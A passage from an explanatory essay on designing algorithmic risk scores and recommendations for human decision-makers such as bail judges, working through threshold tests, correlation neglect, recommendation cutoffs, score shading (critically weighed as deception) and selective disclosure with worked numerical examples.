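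A screener who overruled the tool only because of her own error costs would respond to a displayed score the same way whether it was right or wrong. But the county's screeners were more likely to order an investigation when the displayed score was too low than when the tool correctly displayed the same score. These investigations were also more likely to end with the county offering services or reopening an old case. The tool was supposed to flag the highest-risk families, and closing a flagged case required a supervisor's approval. Screeners investigated about the same share of these families whether or not the flag appeared.

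This is good evidence that the overrides contained information, but it has two weaknesses. The glitch wasn't random, and the cases whose scores were too low seem to have been riskier than even their correct scores implied. Screeners could also look up the correct records in another system, so much of what they knew was information the tool should have had, and they might add less to a tool that worked.

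The evidence on scores that were too high is less reassuring. In the 41 cases where the tool wrongly displayed the flag, screeners investigated more often, and the investigations were less often justified. So few cases are only weak evidence, but the pattern would make sense if needing a supervisor's approval made overrides harder.

### Decisions that no error costs could explain

The glitch study shows that people have information the machine lacks, but it doesn't show where their thresholds lie. When overrides turn out badly, the cause may be differing error costs or mistaken beliefs. Research on discrimination has long faced the same difficulty. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) points out that standard outcome-based tests detect racial bias whether it comes from preferences or from inaccurate stereotypes.

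Rambachan looks for decisions that would make no sense under any costs the judge might assign to errors. He treats those costs as unknown and allows her any amount of private information. He then asks whether any threshold could have produced her decisions if her beliefs were accurate.

Suppose a judge's error costs may depend on a defendant's race but on nothing else in the file. Among defendants of one race who have missed a court date before, 25 per cent of those she releases fail to appear. If she releases only people whose risk is below her threshold for that race, the threshold must be at least 0.25.

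She also detains 40 out of every 100 people with no previous arrests. Of the 60 she releases, 4 fail to appear. The record of a more lenient colleague who sees the same mix of people puts an upper limit on how many of the other 40 would have failed. He releases 95 out of 100, and 6 of them fail to appear. Even if the remaining 5 would all have failed too, the total would be 11. Subtracting the 4 failures among the people she released leaves at most 7 among the 40 she detained, or 17.5 per cent. Since she detains only people whose risk is above her threshold, the threshold can't be higher than 0.175.

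No threshold is both at least 0.25 and at most 0.175, so the judge must be ranking defendants wrongly. She releases some people who are riskier than others she detains.

The same calculation can reveal a cost bias. If only 8 per cent of the released defendants with a prior missed court date had failed to appear, her threshold would lie between 0.08 and 0.175, a range that includes 0.10 but not the principal's 0.20. If her beliefs are accurate, she must care more about misses relative to false alarms than the principal does.

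Rambachan applied the test to New York City judges who decided bail between 2008 and 2013, using failure to appear as the outcome. At least 20 per cent of them made systematic prediction mistakes, treating the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were. This figure is a minimum and counts only judges whose decisions no threshold could explain. It is consistent with the 90 per cent in the mid-Atlantic city because a judge can do worse than good software without making any mistake that this test would detect.

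The test depends on two assumptions. The first is that some facts in the file affect only the judge's beliefs and not her costs. Suppose she is reluctant to detain parents of young children because detention harms the children. A researcher who assumes that parenthood matters only as a predictor of risk will mistake this concern for an error. Rambachan suggests repeating the test under different assumptions about which facts affect costs. The second is that some evidence, such as the outcomes of defendants released by a more lenient colleague, limits what the missing outcomes could be. Without both assumptions, some combination of costs and private information can explain almost any set of decisions.

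Even with both assumptions, the test can't detect someone who overestimates every defendant's odds by the same factor. The judge who thinks the prior risk is 36 per cent would pass with an apparent threshold of 0.10, just like the judge with costs of 1 and 9. Rambachan can estimate how much a judge overstates or understates the difference in risk between two groups, but not whether she overestimates risk overall.

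When a judge faces deviation costs, the recommendation also affects her costs, so one should adjust the method slightly and compare only defendants with the same recommendation. This gives a separate range for each of her two thresholds.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A judge can also reach the wrong probability by counting a defendant's record twice. Suppose a record like his is four times as common among people who later have a bad outcome as among those who don't. The software has already taken the record into account, but other facts outweigh it, and the software puts his risk at about 6 per cent, or odds of 1 to 16. The judge multiplies the odds by 4 again and gets 1 to 4, a probability of 0.20, which is the principal's threshold for detention. Any further sign of trouble will make her detain him, even if her error costs match the principal's.

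This mistake is a form of *correlation neglect*, which means treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source. The same judge would make the opposite mistake with a reassuring record. If the software had already used that record and still put a defendant's odds at 1 to 1, she would divide them by 4 and come close to releasing him. Someone who saw only cases like this one could therefore mistake the error for excessive caution. A judge who simply cares more about misses, however, leans towards detention in both cases. The direction of the error in correlation neglect depends on facts the software has already used, so a court that keeps the files can check for it.

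*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who makes this mistake but has the same error costs as the organisation. Advice helps to the extent that it adds to what the person already knows, and harms to the extent that the person misuses it. If the AI's information partly overlaps with the person's, a weak AI makes decisions worse, while a strong enough one improves them. If the overlap is large, showing the person the advice is never best, and it is better for either the person or the AI to decide alone. The earlier guarantee that a recommendation can't hurt on average therefore requires correct beliefs as well as shared costs.

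The model assumes that people neglect the overlap, and there is experimental evidence that some experts do. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information that the AI lacked. The context improved their performance on average, but the predictions did not. The paper attributes the predictions' failure to help to errors in how the radiologists updated their beliefs. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

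Radiologists can make either error even when their error costs match the hospital's. A hospital that saw its radiologists disagree with the AI might suspect them of protecting themselves against lawsuits and try to reassure them about liability. That reassurance would not correct the mistake of a radiologist who had counted the same shadow on the image twice.

Advice may change how people use information only they have. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* reports another experiment with radiologists. Without AI advice, clinical history helped them most in the cases where it was most valuable. When they also saw the AI's advice, this relationship reversed. A hospital that measured their skill without the AI could therefore overestimate how much private information they would contribute when using it.

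### Measuring one person's threshold

To estimate a particular judge's threshold $q$, a principal needs to know what she believed when she decided. The simplest way to learn this is to have her enter her estimate of the risk before each decision. The court could store the estimate with the recommendation, the score she saw, her final action and any outcome. The estimate at which she switches from release to detention is her apparent threshold. If she enters 15 per cent and detains, her error costs are the likely reason. If she enters 30 per cent for people whose true risk is 15 per cent, her beliefs are wrong.

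Checking the two judges' estimates against outcomes can tell them apart, even though their decisions are identical. The check is possible near each judge's threshold because she releases the people just below it. Suppose a judge releases everyone whose risk she puts below 10 per cent. If about 9 per cent of those with estimates between 8 and 10 per cent have a bad outcome, her estimates are accurate near her threshold. The judge who overestimates everyone's risk would fail this check. Her threshold would be a stated risk of 20 per cent, but only about 10 per cent of the people just below it would have a bad outcome.

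A second estimate, entered before she sees the recommendation, would show how much weight she gives to the machine. But the freelancers in Almog's experiments were reluctant to let others see them abandon a first answer. The court could instead collect such estimates on old cases with known outcomes. These cases would work well for studying her beliefs, but they would be less useful for studying her threshold because nobody will blame her for a mistake in a case that closed years ago.

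To measure a deviation cost, the court could adapt Albright's Kentucky comparison, using random assignment instead of the law. It would show the judge the same risk score in comparable cases, but add the resulting recommendation only in some of them, chosen at random. Any difference in the judge's decisions would then be due to something other than new information about the defendant.

Without stated estimates, the court would have to rely on outcomes, and one judge rarely produces enough of them. Suppose the court randomly released half of the people whom the judge with costs of 1 and 9 wanted to detain against a recommendation to release. In 1,000 cases, this would yield about 55 outcomes. These people's true average risk is 17 per cent, but the estimate would have a standard error of about 5 points, so the court couldn't tell whether the true figure was above or below 20 per cent. It would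 need roughly 13,000 cases to do so. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city had about 610 cases each over three and a half years, and Angelova and colleagues found their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to show how well each one performed.

A judge who knows that the court is using her stated estimates to work out her threshold could enter 25 per cent for every defendant she wants to detain, and since she detains them, the court couldn't check those estimates against outcomes. The court could discourage this by releasing a small random share of the people she wants to detain and checking what happens to them. Releasing those she puts between 10 and 20 per cent shouldn't leave the principal worse off on average, because it would have preferred to release them anyway. For those above 20 per cent, the principal would have to accept some extra losses, and a court might well find that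 it has no legal power to release people by lottery.

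## Where should the principal set the recommendation threshold?

Once a court has estimated a judge's threshold, one option is to change only when the software recommends detention, leaving her powers and error costs as they are. The principal wants to detain anyone whose risk is above 0.20, so the recommendation threshold $m$ should be 0.20 if the software makes the decisions. But the judge combines the recommendation with what she learns in court, and the threshold that helps her most can be far from 0.20.

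### The best recommendation is not the best decision

The toy case from McLaughlin and Spiess can be solved by hand. The outcome is bad exactly when the machine's random number $M$ and the judge's random number $H$ add up to 1 or more. Given only $M$, the risk equals $M$, so a machine deciding alone should detain whenever $M$ is above 0.20. Suppose instead that the machine recommends detention when $M$ is above $m$ and release otherwise, and the judge decides.

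After a recommendation to detain, she knows that $M$ lies between $m$ and 1. If her own number is above $1-m$, the outcome is certain to be bad. If it is lower, the risk is $H/(1-m)$, so someone with a decision threshold of $x$ detains when $H$ is above $x(1-m)$. On a plot of $H$ against $M$, her mistakes fill two triangles. The misses have an area of $x^2(1-m)^2/2$ and the false alarms an area of $(1-x)^2(1-m)^2/2$. Multiplying each by what it costs the principal gives a loss of $(1-m)^2L(x)$, where

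$$L(x) = \frac{c_M x^2 + c_F(1-x)^2}{2}.$$

After a recommendation to release, $M$ lies between 0 and $m$, and the same steps give a loss of $m^2L(x)$. The total is

$$L(x)\left[m^2 + (1-m)^2\right].$$

The bracket is smallest at $m = 1/2$ whatever the error costs are, so the costs determine how the judge uses her own number but not where the machine's threshold should be. A recommendation is useful here because it narrows the range of possible values of $M$. The loss grows with the square of that range's width, so two equal ranges are better than a wide one and a narrow one.

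When the judge shares the principal's costs of 1 and 4, the average loss per case without a recommendation, $L(0.20)$, is 0.40. A recommendation threshold of 1/2 lowers the loss to 0.20, while a threshold of 0.20 lowers it only to 0.272. At 0.20 the machine recommends detention in four cases out of five, so the judge learns very little from its recommendations.

McLaughlin and Spiess's Proposition 6 states that the best recommendation threshold is not generally $p^*$ and generally depends on the deviation costs. Their proof consists of this example, so the proposition doesn't establish how far apart the two thresholds usually are. In the bail example they coincide, assuming the software's recommendations come from a score that behaves like the judge's impressions, with a bell curve for each of the two groups of defendants. The software's existing cutoff is where its evidence puts the risk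 at exactly 0.20. For a judge with the principal's costs, moving the cutoff in either direction makes things worse, because the prior risk equals the principal's threshold, which makes the problem symmetric.

### A biased judge and a judge who fears blame

McLaughlin and Spiess work out whether the threshold should move to compensate for a judge's deviation costs, but not for a fixed difference between the judge's and the principal's error costs. The comparison below extends their toy case to cover both.

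A judge with fixed costs of 1 and 9 has a threshold $q$ of 0.10 after either recommendation. The principal's loss is then $L(q)[m^2+(1-m)^2]$, which is still smallest at $m = 1/2$. The judge's bias raises the loss by 6.25 per cent at every $m$, because $L(0.10)$ is 0.425 instead of 0.40.

Now take the judge who shares the principal's costs but bears a deviation cost after a recommendation to detain. Her threshold is $q_s$ after that recommendation and $p^*$ after a recommendation to release. The loss becomes

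$$L(p^*)\,m^2 + L(q_s)(1-m)^2,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$m = \frac{L(q_s)}{L(p^*)+L(q_s)}.$$

Because $L(q_s)$ is greater than $L(p^*)$, the best $m$ is above 1/2. The machine should recommend detention less often, so that fear of blame distorts her choice in fewer cases. When $\Delta_M$ is 5, $q_s$ is 0.10 and the best $m$ is 0.515. The table gives the principal's average loss per case.

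| Recommendation threshold | Judge with the principal's costs | Judge with fixed costs of 1 and 9 | Principal's costs plus $\Delta_M = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.2720 | 0.2890 | 0.2880 |
| 0.50 | 0.2000 | 0.2125 | 0.2063 |
| 0.515 | 0.2002 | 0.2127 | 0.2061 |
| 0.60 | 0.2080 | 0.2210 | 0.2120 |

Moving the threshold from $m = 1/2$ to 0.515 recovers only about 3 per cent of the 0.00625 that the deviation cost adds to the loss at $m = 1/2$. Even if $\Delta_M$ grows without limit, so that the judge never releases anyone the machine recommends detaining unless she is certain, the best $m$ is only 0.556 and recovers about 11 per cent of the added loss. (In general, the most that can be recovered in this example is $p^*/(2-p^*)$, which would be a third if both errors were equally costly.) Using the principal's own threshold of 0.20 for recommendations does far more damage than either bias,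 so a court that has done this should probably address it first.

A fixed bias leaves the best threshold unchanged only in the toy case, where it raises the loss by the same percentage after both recommendations. In the bail example, the bias does most of its harm after recommendations to release. With the bell-curve score, the best policy for the judge with costs of 1 and 9 is to recommend detention for about 35 per cent of defendants, up from 32. This judge already detains too many people, but recommending detention more often moves the borderline cases out of the group recommended for release. That makes a release recommendation more reassuring, and she overrules about 13.5 per cent of those recommendations instead of 16. For the judge with the deviation cost, the best policy is to recommend detention less often, for about 30 per cent of defendants.

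So the court would need to know which kind of judge it has before deciding which way to move the cutoff. The gain from moving it is small, though. The principal's loss per 1,000 defendants falls from 330 to just under 329 for the first judge and from 304 to a little over 303 for the second.

### When to give the over-followed recommendation less often

Proposition 7 in McLaughlin and Spiess shows which way deviation costs move the best recommendation threshold in a wider class of cases. The threshold rises if $\Delta_M$ rises slightly from zero, and it falls if $\Delta_F$ rises slightly. If people follow one recommendation too readily, the principal should give it a little less often.

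The proposition needs the same conditions as the two-cutoff rule, including independence between the machine's and the judge's information. Both kinds of information must also vary continuously, and the risk must change smoothly with each. Without deviation costs, there must be a single best threshold, with the loss curving upwards around it. The proof derives how the best threshold starts to move as deviation costs rise from zero, so the result holds only when those costs are near zero. A $\Delta_M$ of 5 is not near zero, since it is larger than the basic cost of a miss. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge pathological cases in which the threshold moves the opposite way.

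Neither example above meets all the conditions. In the toy case, the risk jumps from 0 to 1 instead of changing smoothly. In the bail example, the judge's impression and the software's score are both noisy readings of how the defendant will behave, so a defendant who looks bad on one tends to look bad on the other. This correlation seems likely to be common, since it occurs whenever two observers independently pick up signs of the same outcome. Still, the threshold moves in the predicted direction in both examples, and in the toy case it does so whatever the size of the deviation cost.

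### How the judge responds to a new threshold

The gains are so small partly because a Bayesian judge adjusts to the change. If the machine recommends detention less often, the defendants it still recommends detaining are riskier on average, so she gives that recommendation more weight. The recommendation to release now covers some riskier defendants, so she gives that recommendation less weight. Both adjustments make her more willing to detain, which partly offsets the effect the principal wanted.

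In the toy case, raising $m$ from 0.50 to 0.515 lowers the cutoff on the judge's own number from 0.050 to 0.048 after a recommendation to detain, and from 0.600 to 0.588 after a recommendation to release. The share of defendants she releases rises from 32.5 to 32.6 per cent. Without the deviation cost, she would release 35 per cent.

Raising the threshold further, to an $m$ of 0.90, increases the loss to 0.33. The machine then almost never recommends detention, so fear of overruling it hardly matters. But a "release" recommendation now means only that $M$ is below 0.90, so she detains whenever her own number is above 0.28, which is not far from the 0.20 she would use without the machine.

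These results assume she knows where the threshold is. McLaughlin and Spiess mention several ways a real person might not. She might assume the recommendation is what the machine would decide by itself. She might overlook her own deviation cost and assume the designer had no reason to allow for it. Or she might understand only a simplified description of how the recommendations work.

The first misreading can greatly increase the principal's loss. Suppose a judge with the principal's costs believes that the machine recommends detention whenever its own estimate is above 0.20, but the court has set $m$ to 0.50. She then gives too little weight to "detain" and too much to "release". After a recommendation to release, she releases anyone with a number up to 0.84, when she should stop at 0.60. The principal's average loss is 0.353, compared with 0.20 if she had understood the threshold and 0.272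 if the court had used the threshold she believed in. For this judge the best $m$ is about 0.30, with a loss of 0.249.

A court that moved the threshold to 0.50 without telling anyone would therefore have made things worse. It could still get the full benefit by explaining the rule, provided that the judges understood and remembered the explanation. (The second misreading matters much less here, because a judge who believes that $m$ is 0.50 when it is 0.515 chooses almost the same cutoffs.)

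The word "release" is also awkward. With $m$ at 0.50, the machine recommends releasing a defendant whose estimated risk is 40 per cent. That is twice the principal's threshold, so a judge with no information of her own would be wrong to follow the advice. The recommendation makes sense only if she combines it with her own information. A court might find this hard to defend after a release that went badly. It could avoid the problem by describing the two groups instead, for example by telling the judge that defendants in the lower-risk group have an average risk of 25 per cent.

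### Shading the score

Software that shows a risk score gives the principal a more powerful tool, at least with a judge who takes the score at face value. The judge with costs of 1 and 9 detains when the odds of a bad outcome are above 1 to 9, but the principal wants her to detain only when they are above 1 to 4. If the software multiplies the true odds by 4/9 before showing them, true odds of 1 to 4 (a 20 per cent risk) appear as 1 to 9 (a 10 per cent risk), so she detains only when the principal wants her to. A true risk of 50 per cent appears as 31 per cent.

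This cancels her bias exactly. If she multiplies the odds on the screen by the likelihood ratio of her own evidence, the odds she reaches are always 4/9 of the correct odds. Her odds pass 1 to 9 exactly when the correct odds pass 1 to 4, so she makes the principal's choice in every case, including those in which her private information determines the choice. In the bail example, her loss per 1,000 defendants would fall from 330 to 298, a far larger reduction than any change to the recommendation threshold could achieve.

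The adjustment achieves nothing if the judge knows about it. She sees 10 per cent, works out that the true risk is 20 per cent, and detains as before. The laboratory studies of warnings suggest that people adjust too little to a change in a signal, so a real judge might undo only part of the adjustment. If she undid half of it, measured in log odds, she would start to detain at a true risk of 14 per cent. Her correction would probably also grow with experience, as she noticed that people shown as 10 per cent risks failed to appear 20 per cent of the time.

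A shaded score also helps only the judge the court designed it for. A colleague who shares the principal's costs and takes the same score at face value would release people with a true risk of up to 36 per cent. In the bail example, her loss per 1,000 defendants would rise from 298 to 330, exactly cancelling the gain from the first judge. The court could adjust the score separately for each judge, but it rarely has enough data to estimate one judge's threshold well. Two judges who compared their scores for the same defendant would also discover the adjustments.

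The most serious objection to shading the score is that it is deception. The court would be giving a judge a false probability to get a decision that she would not make if she knew the truth. A defence lawyer may also quote the number, an appeal court may review it, and a pretrial officer may use it to decide how closely to supervise someone. None of them has the bias that the false number is meant to cancel. Once judges learn that the court has shaded one score, they also have good reason to distrust the accurate ones.

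One argument for adjusting the threshold is that the judge acts for the public and has no right to substitute her own error costs for the public's, so getting her to apply the right threshold wrongs nobody. That may justify overruling her openly, but it doesn't follow that the court may mislead her. A better argument is that judges might agree to the adjustment in advance, as some people set their watches five minutes fast. This removes most of the deception, but it also removes most of the effect, because judges who know about the adjustment tend to allow for it, as people with fast watches often do.

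The objection is much weaker against moving a recommendation threshold, because a recommendation is not an estimate. If the court publishes the threshold, a judge can work out what each recommendation implies, and the calculations above assume that she does. The court is then choosing how to summarize the machine's information, a choice it has to make wherever it sets the threshold.

Scores can also be distorted unintentionally. Engineers often account for unequal error costs by giving misses more weight during training. If misses count four times as much, a standard model will, if training goes well, produce odds four times the true odds, so a true risk of 20 per cent appears as 50 per cent. This is harmless if the software acts alone, with a cutoff at 50 per cent. But a judge who reads the score as a probability and then applies her own costs counts the seriousness of a miss twice. The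 judge with costs of 1 and 9 would start to detain at a true risk of less than 3 per cent.

Weighted training also has a problem that Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) identify in *Misaligned by Design*. In two applications, they find that it would have been better to train the model on a loss function that ignored the human's costs and adjust its predictions to those costs afterwards. They explain that a model has to learn both to tell cases apart and where to draw the line, and weights that help with the line can interfere with learning to tell cases apart. In the extreme case where misses count for nearly everything, a model that flags everyone already has a low training loss, and learning who is really at risk would lower it only slightly. Leaving the costs out of training gives the principal an accurate score, which it can use to set a recommendation threshold and change it later without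 retraining.

### Learning from what people do with recommendations

All of this requires the principal to know the judge's costs and what her private information is like. A more practical approach is to observe how people respond to recommendations and design the recommendations around their responses.

In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) assume that a person follows the algorithm with some probability $\theta$ at each step and otherwise acts as usual. The algorithm then chooses the advice that gives the best result from this mixture. They don't ask why people deviate from the advice.

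They illustrate it with a problem that has two steps. One of its states could stand for a newly introduced treatment that a doctor isn't used to prescribing. Her usual treatment leads to a good result that lasts. The new one brings a small extra benefit at once and the same lasting result, but only if she also follows the algorithm's advice at the next step. Her habit at that point, which she has had little occasion to test, leads to a lasting bad result. If each period counts half as much as the one before, the usual treatment is worth 0.50 and the new one 0.55. If she follows the advice only with probability $\theta$, the value of recommending the new treatment is

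$$0.5 + \theta(\theta - 0.95).$$

The algorithm should therefore recommend the better treatment only if she follows advice more than 95 per cent of the time, and otherwise leave her to her usual treatment. At 80 per cent, recommending the better treatment yields a value of 0.38, well below what she would have achieved with no algorithm, because she sometimes starts the new treatment and then returns to the usual one. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that in problems like this one, the damage from ignoring partial adherence can be arbitrarily large.

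Their model doesn't help much with bail, however. If there is only one decision and $\theta$ is the same whatever the algorithm recommends, the expected result is $\theta$ times the value of the recommended action plus a term that the recommendation can't affect. The best advice is then the best action for any $\theta$ above zero. Partial adherence matters in their example because once the doctor has followed one recommendation, ignoring the next is dangerous. In the toy case, the best recommendation differs from the best decision because the judge instead learns from the recommendation and combines it with private information, which the doctor in their model doesn't have.

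They also report a field study in which Alibaba changed its recommendations to suit the people receiving them. Its warehouse software recommended a box size for each order, and workers often chose another. Sometimes they had information the software lacked, such as that an item could be folded. In other cases they may have picked a larger box to make packing easier, which is a difference in costs like the social worker's. Sun and colleagues (2022) predicted how likely workers were to repack each order and changed the recommended size when the chance was above 50 per cent. Deviations fell by 19.3 per cent and packing time by 4.5 per cent. The saving in time is the more convincing result, because software can always reduce deviations by recommending what people were going to do anyway.

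### Advice for the cases where people will take it

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) observe in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* that a recommendation matters only when it changes somebody's decision. For each group of cases that look alike to the algorithm, the designer should therefore ask which action is best in the cases where the person would follow the advice but would otherwise have acted differently. That action can differ from the best one for the group as a whole.

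An online experiment tested this with 1,083 people, who each decided whether to hire 25 fictional applicants. The participants knew whether each applicant wanted a job in engineering, sales or communications. The algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. Everyone knew how role and type together determined who was good. All the engineers were good, as were 60 per cent of the sales applicants and 40 per cent of those in communications. A rational person could get 76 per cent of the decisions right using either role or type alone.

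One version of the algorithm recommended what it would have decided by itself, which was to hire every type except A. A second version also recommended against hiring type E. At least half of all type E applicants were good, but they included engineers, whom the participants already knew to be good and could be expected to hire regardless. Fewer than half of the type E applicants for other roles were good, so the second version gave the right advice about the applicants for whom the participants needed it.

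| Recommendations | Correct decisions | Recommendations overruled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| What the algorithm would decide alone | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Adjusted for the cases where people need advice | 81.6% | 25.6% |

With the first version, participants did no better than the algorithm alone. With the second, they did better than either people or the algorithm could alone, and they overruled the algorithm more often. A company that judged its software by how often managers followed it would have chosen the first version, despite its worse results.

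McLaughlin and Spiess also tried two versions that sometimes gave no recommendation. Both did better than the first version in the table. Perfectly rational participants would have done best with one of them, making a single mistake in 25 decisions, but real participants got 80.1 per cent right, which is statistically indistinguishable from 81.6. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that people decide less well when recommendations are too complex. Of the 961 participants who received recommendations, 376 got at least one question about their own algorithm wrong. The adjusted versions had a clear advantage only among those who answered every question correctly.

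The experiment supports the claim that the best advice can differ from the best decision, with real people who had to work out the implications for themselves. It doesn't test what happens when participants' error costs differ from the principal's, because a wrong hire and a wrong rejection reduced a participant's chance of a $2 bonus equally, and the principal also counted them equally. The designers also knew exactly what the participants knew, whereas a court can't know exactly what its judges know.

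### Designing from past mistakes

For a principal without that knowledge, McLaughlin and Spiess propose a rule based on decisions people made before they had any recommendations. For bail, the court would examine these decisions for a group of defendants who look alike to the software. It would recommend release for the group if enough of those the judges detained would have done well, and detention if enough of those they released had a bad outcome. If neither were true, it would make no recommendation.

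The right threshold depends on the principal's error costs and on how selectively people follow the advice. If judges were equally likely to follow the advice whether or not they had been mistaken, the court should recommend release when the average risk among the detained members of the group is 20 per cent or less. If judges are twice as likely to follow advice that corrects a mistake as advice that would create one, the court can recommend release up to an average risk of 33 per cent, because judges will tend to ignore the recommendation for the riskier people in the group. The algorithm recommended against hiring type E for the same reason.

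The court can apply the rule without estimating a judge's error costs. If she detains too many people because she fears misses, the record will contain mistaken detentions, just as it would if she held a wrong belief. The rule does require that she be no more willing to follow advice in cases where following it does harm than in other cases. That seems reasonable for an overcautious judge, because she will accept a recommendation to release when her own evidence is least alarming, and those are also the cases in which detention was most likely to have been a mistake. The requirement is less safe for a hiring manager who follows the software whenever it favours a friend.

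The bigger obstacle is the selective labels problem. Courts can't count mistaken detentions because they never learn what detained defendants would have done if released. McLaughlin and Spiess assume these outcomes are known when they derive the rule, and they list missing outcomes among the practical difficulties. A court would have to estimate them, perhaps from the records of more lenient judges.

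Another 2024 study, *The Value of AI Advice* by Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, tailors the advice to each expert and accounts for the effort of considering it. It tests errors with unequal costs only on simulated experts, so it can't show whether real people with unusual costs would respond as expected.

An organisation could also try several recommendation rules at random and keep, for each group of cases, the recommendation that led to the best results. It then wouldn't have to guess when people will follow advice. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this works if a person's response to a recommendation doesn't depend on what the software recommends in other cases. A Bayesian judge violates that condition, because what she learns about one defendant from "detain" depends on how often she sees it for the others. If a court combined the best parts of several old rules into a new one, the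 judges would have to learn what its recommendations meant, and the court would have to test it again.

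## When is it better to show the person less than the machine knows?

Any recommendation leaves out information. A judge who reads "release" doesn't learn whether the software estimated the risk at 2 or 19 per cent. If her error costs differ from the principal's, hiding the number can bring her decisions closer to what the principal wants, even when she knows exactly what is hidden and why.

An invented example, which comes from none of the papers on the subject, shows this in its simplest form. Suppose that the judge has no private information, that the software's scores are accurate, and that they are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the judge with costs of 1 and 9 sees the score, she detains everyone above 0.10. The principal would release the defendants between 0.10 and 0.20, and detaining one of them with a risk of $p$ costs it an extra $1-5p$. Averaged over all cases, the extra loss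 is

$$\int_{0.10}^{0.20} (1-5p)\,dp = 0.025.$$

Now suppose the court shows her only a recommendation, with the cutoff at 0.20. The defendants recommended for release have risks between 0 and 0.20, or 0.10 on average. She can't tell them apart, so she treats each as having a risk of 0.10, which is just low enough for her to release them. The defendants recommended for detention have an average risk of 0.60, and she detains them. She now does what the principal wants in every case, and the extra loss disappears.

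A more cautious judge with a threshold of 0.08 would detain everyone, because the average in the release group would be above her threshold with this cutoff. The court has to lower the cutoff to 0.16, which brings the average down to 0.08. The only extra loss then comes from defendants between 0.16 and 0.20. It is 0.004 per case, compared with 0.036 if she saw the scores.

This is Bayesian persuasion. The court doesn't mislead the judge, because she knows the rule and her beliefs are correct on average. In the first example, a fifth of defendants are in a group with a 10 per cent risk and the rest are in a group with a 60 per cent risk, which averages to the true 50 per cent. The court only chooses how to group defendants, and it puts the ones they disagree about with the ones they both want to release.

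The court also has to commit to the rule in advance. With the more cautious judge, it would be tempted to recommend release for a defendant at 0.18. If she suspected that it recommended release whenever the risk was below 0.20, she would stop releasing anyone.

Pooling can work for people with different thresholds, whereas shading the score helps only the judge it was designed for. In the first example, anyone with a threshold between 0.10 and 0.60 follows the recommendation, including the social worker with a threshold of 0.40, who is biased in the opposite direction.

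### What the judge loses

The example leaves out the reason for having a judge: she has information the machine lacks. A judge with a mild worry about a defendant should act differently if the software estimates the risk at 18 per cent than if it estimates 1 per cent, but she can't tell these cases apart if she sees only "release".

The table gives the principal's loss per 1,000 defendants when the judge with costs of 1 and 9 decides. It uses the earlier bail example, with scores that follow a bell curve within each group of defendants.

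| Sensitivity of her private information | She sees only the recommendation | She sees the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 362 |
| 0.5 | 342 | 343 |
| 1 | 330 | 294 |
| 2 | 199 | 170 |
| 3 | 88 | 75 |

Hiding the score from the biased judge helps a lot if she knows nothing else, makes almost no difference at a sensitivity of 0.5, and does harm above that. At a sensitivity of 1, the biased judge who sees the score produces a slightly lower loss for the principal than the 298 produced by someone who has the principal's own costs but sees only the recommendation.

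Showing the judge less does even more harm in the toy case from McLaughlin and Spiess, where the machine's number and the judge's number together determine the outcome. If she saw the machine's number, she would never make a mistake, whatever her costs. With the best two-way recommendation, the average loss is 0.2125.

### Weakening one message

The court has options between showing everything and showing a plain recommendation. Xu studies software that sends one of two messages and asks how informative each should be. The software has some maximum accuracy, and the principal can choose any less informative version of it. The agent also has a private signal, which is either favourable or unfavourable. In Proposition 8, Xu proves that the principal should either use the software at full strength or keep one message at full strength and weaken the other. (If the prior risk happens to fall exactly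 on a critical value, the best signal can instead be an uninformative one.)

For example, suppose the software flags 96 per cent of the defendants who would have a bad outcome and 24 per cent of the others. If the prior risk is 20 per cent, the risk is 50 per cent for a flagged defendant and about 1 per cent for an unflagged one. The judge's private evidence favours one outcome or the other by 5 to 1, so it points the right way five times out of six.

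After a flag, favourable evidence lowers the risk to 17 per cent. That is still above her threshold of 10 per cent, so she detains every flagged defendant, whatever her evidence shows. The court would like her to use that evidence, and she would if a flag indicated a lower risk. She releases a defendant once the odds fall to 1 to 9, and favourable evidence divides the odds by 5. A flag must therefore indicate odds of no more than 5 to 9, or a risk of about 36 per cent.

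The court can achieve this by also flagging, at random, about 26 per cent of the defendants whom the software would have passed. The principal's loss per 1,000 defendants is then 211, compared with 224 for the software at full strength and 267 without software. The judge's misses rise from 8 at full strength to 38, but her false alarms fall from 192 to 58.

The random flags raise the software's *false-positive rate*, the share of good cases it flags, from 24 to 44 per cent. Its *false-negative rate*, the share of bad cases it passes, falls from 4 to 3 per cent. This is the pattern to expect when the prior risk is below the critical level, here 36 per cent. Above that level, the weakened message is the reassuring one, and Xu describes the best software as having a very low false-positive rate and a moderate false-negative rate. A developer who cares about the final decisions might therefore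 spend money on reducing one kind of error and tolerate the other, even if both looked equally bad in a test of the software alone.

Weakening a message makes sense only when the software is moderately accurate. If the software flagged 95 per cent of bad cases and 5 per cent of good ones, a flagged case would have an 83 per cent risk of being bad. Favourable evidence would lower that risk to 49 per cent, and the principal would want detention too. Xu argues that people with different error costs tend to agree about extreme risks, so very confident software leaves them little to disagree about.

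A court would struggle to defend the random flags in public. About 157 of the defendants who would have done well receive one, and the judge detains 26 of them, although she would have released them all if she had seen all the software's information. Many more benefit, because she now releases 160 of the 192 harmless defendants whom the software flagged for good reason. But the 26 could fairly complain that they were jailed because of a random flag.

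### When no software beats the best software

Requiring the most accurate available algorithm can be worse than providing no algorithm. Xu's Proposition 10 shows that providing none is strictly better at some combination of prior risk and maximum accuracy, unless the agent's threshold equals the principal's or a private signal can settle the matter completely.

It is better not to show the judge the original bail software's recommendations if her private evidence is again 5 to 1. Without them, she releases defendants after favourable evidence and detains them after unfavourable evidence, as the principal would, and the loss is 267. With them, she detains everyone the software recommends detaining, even when her own evidence is favourable, and the loss rises to 293.

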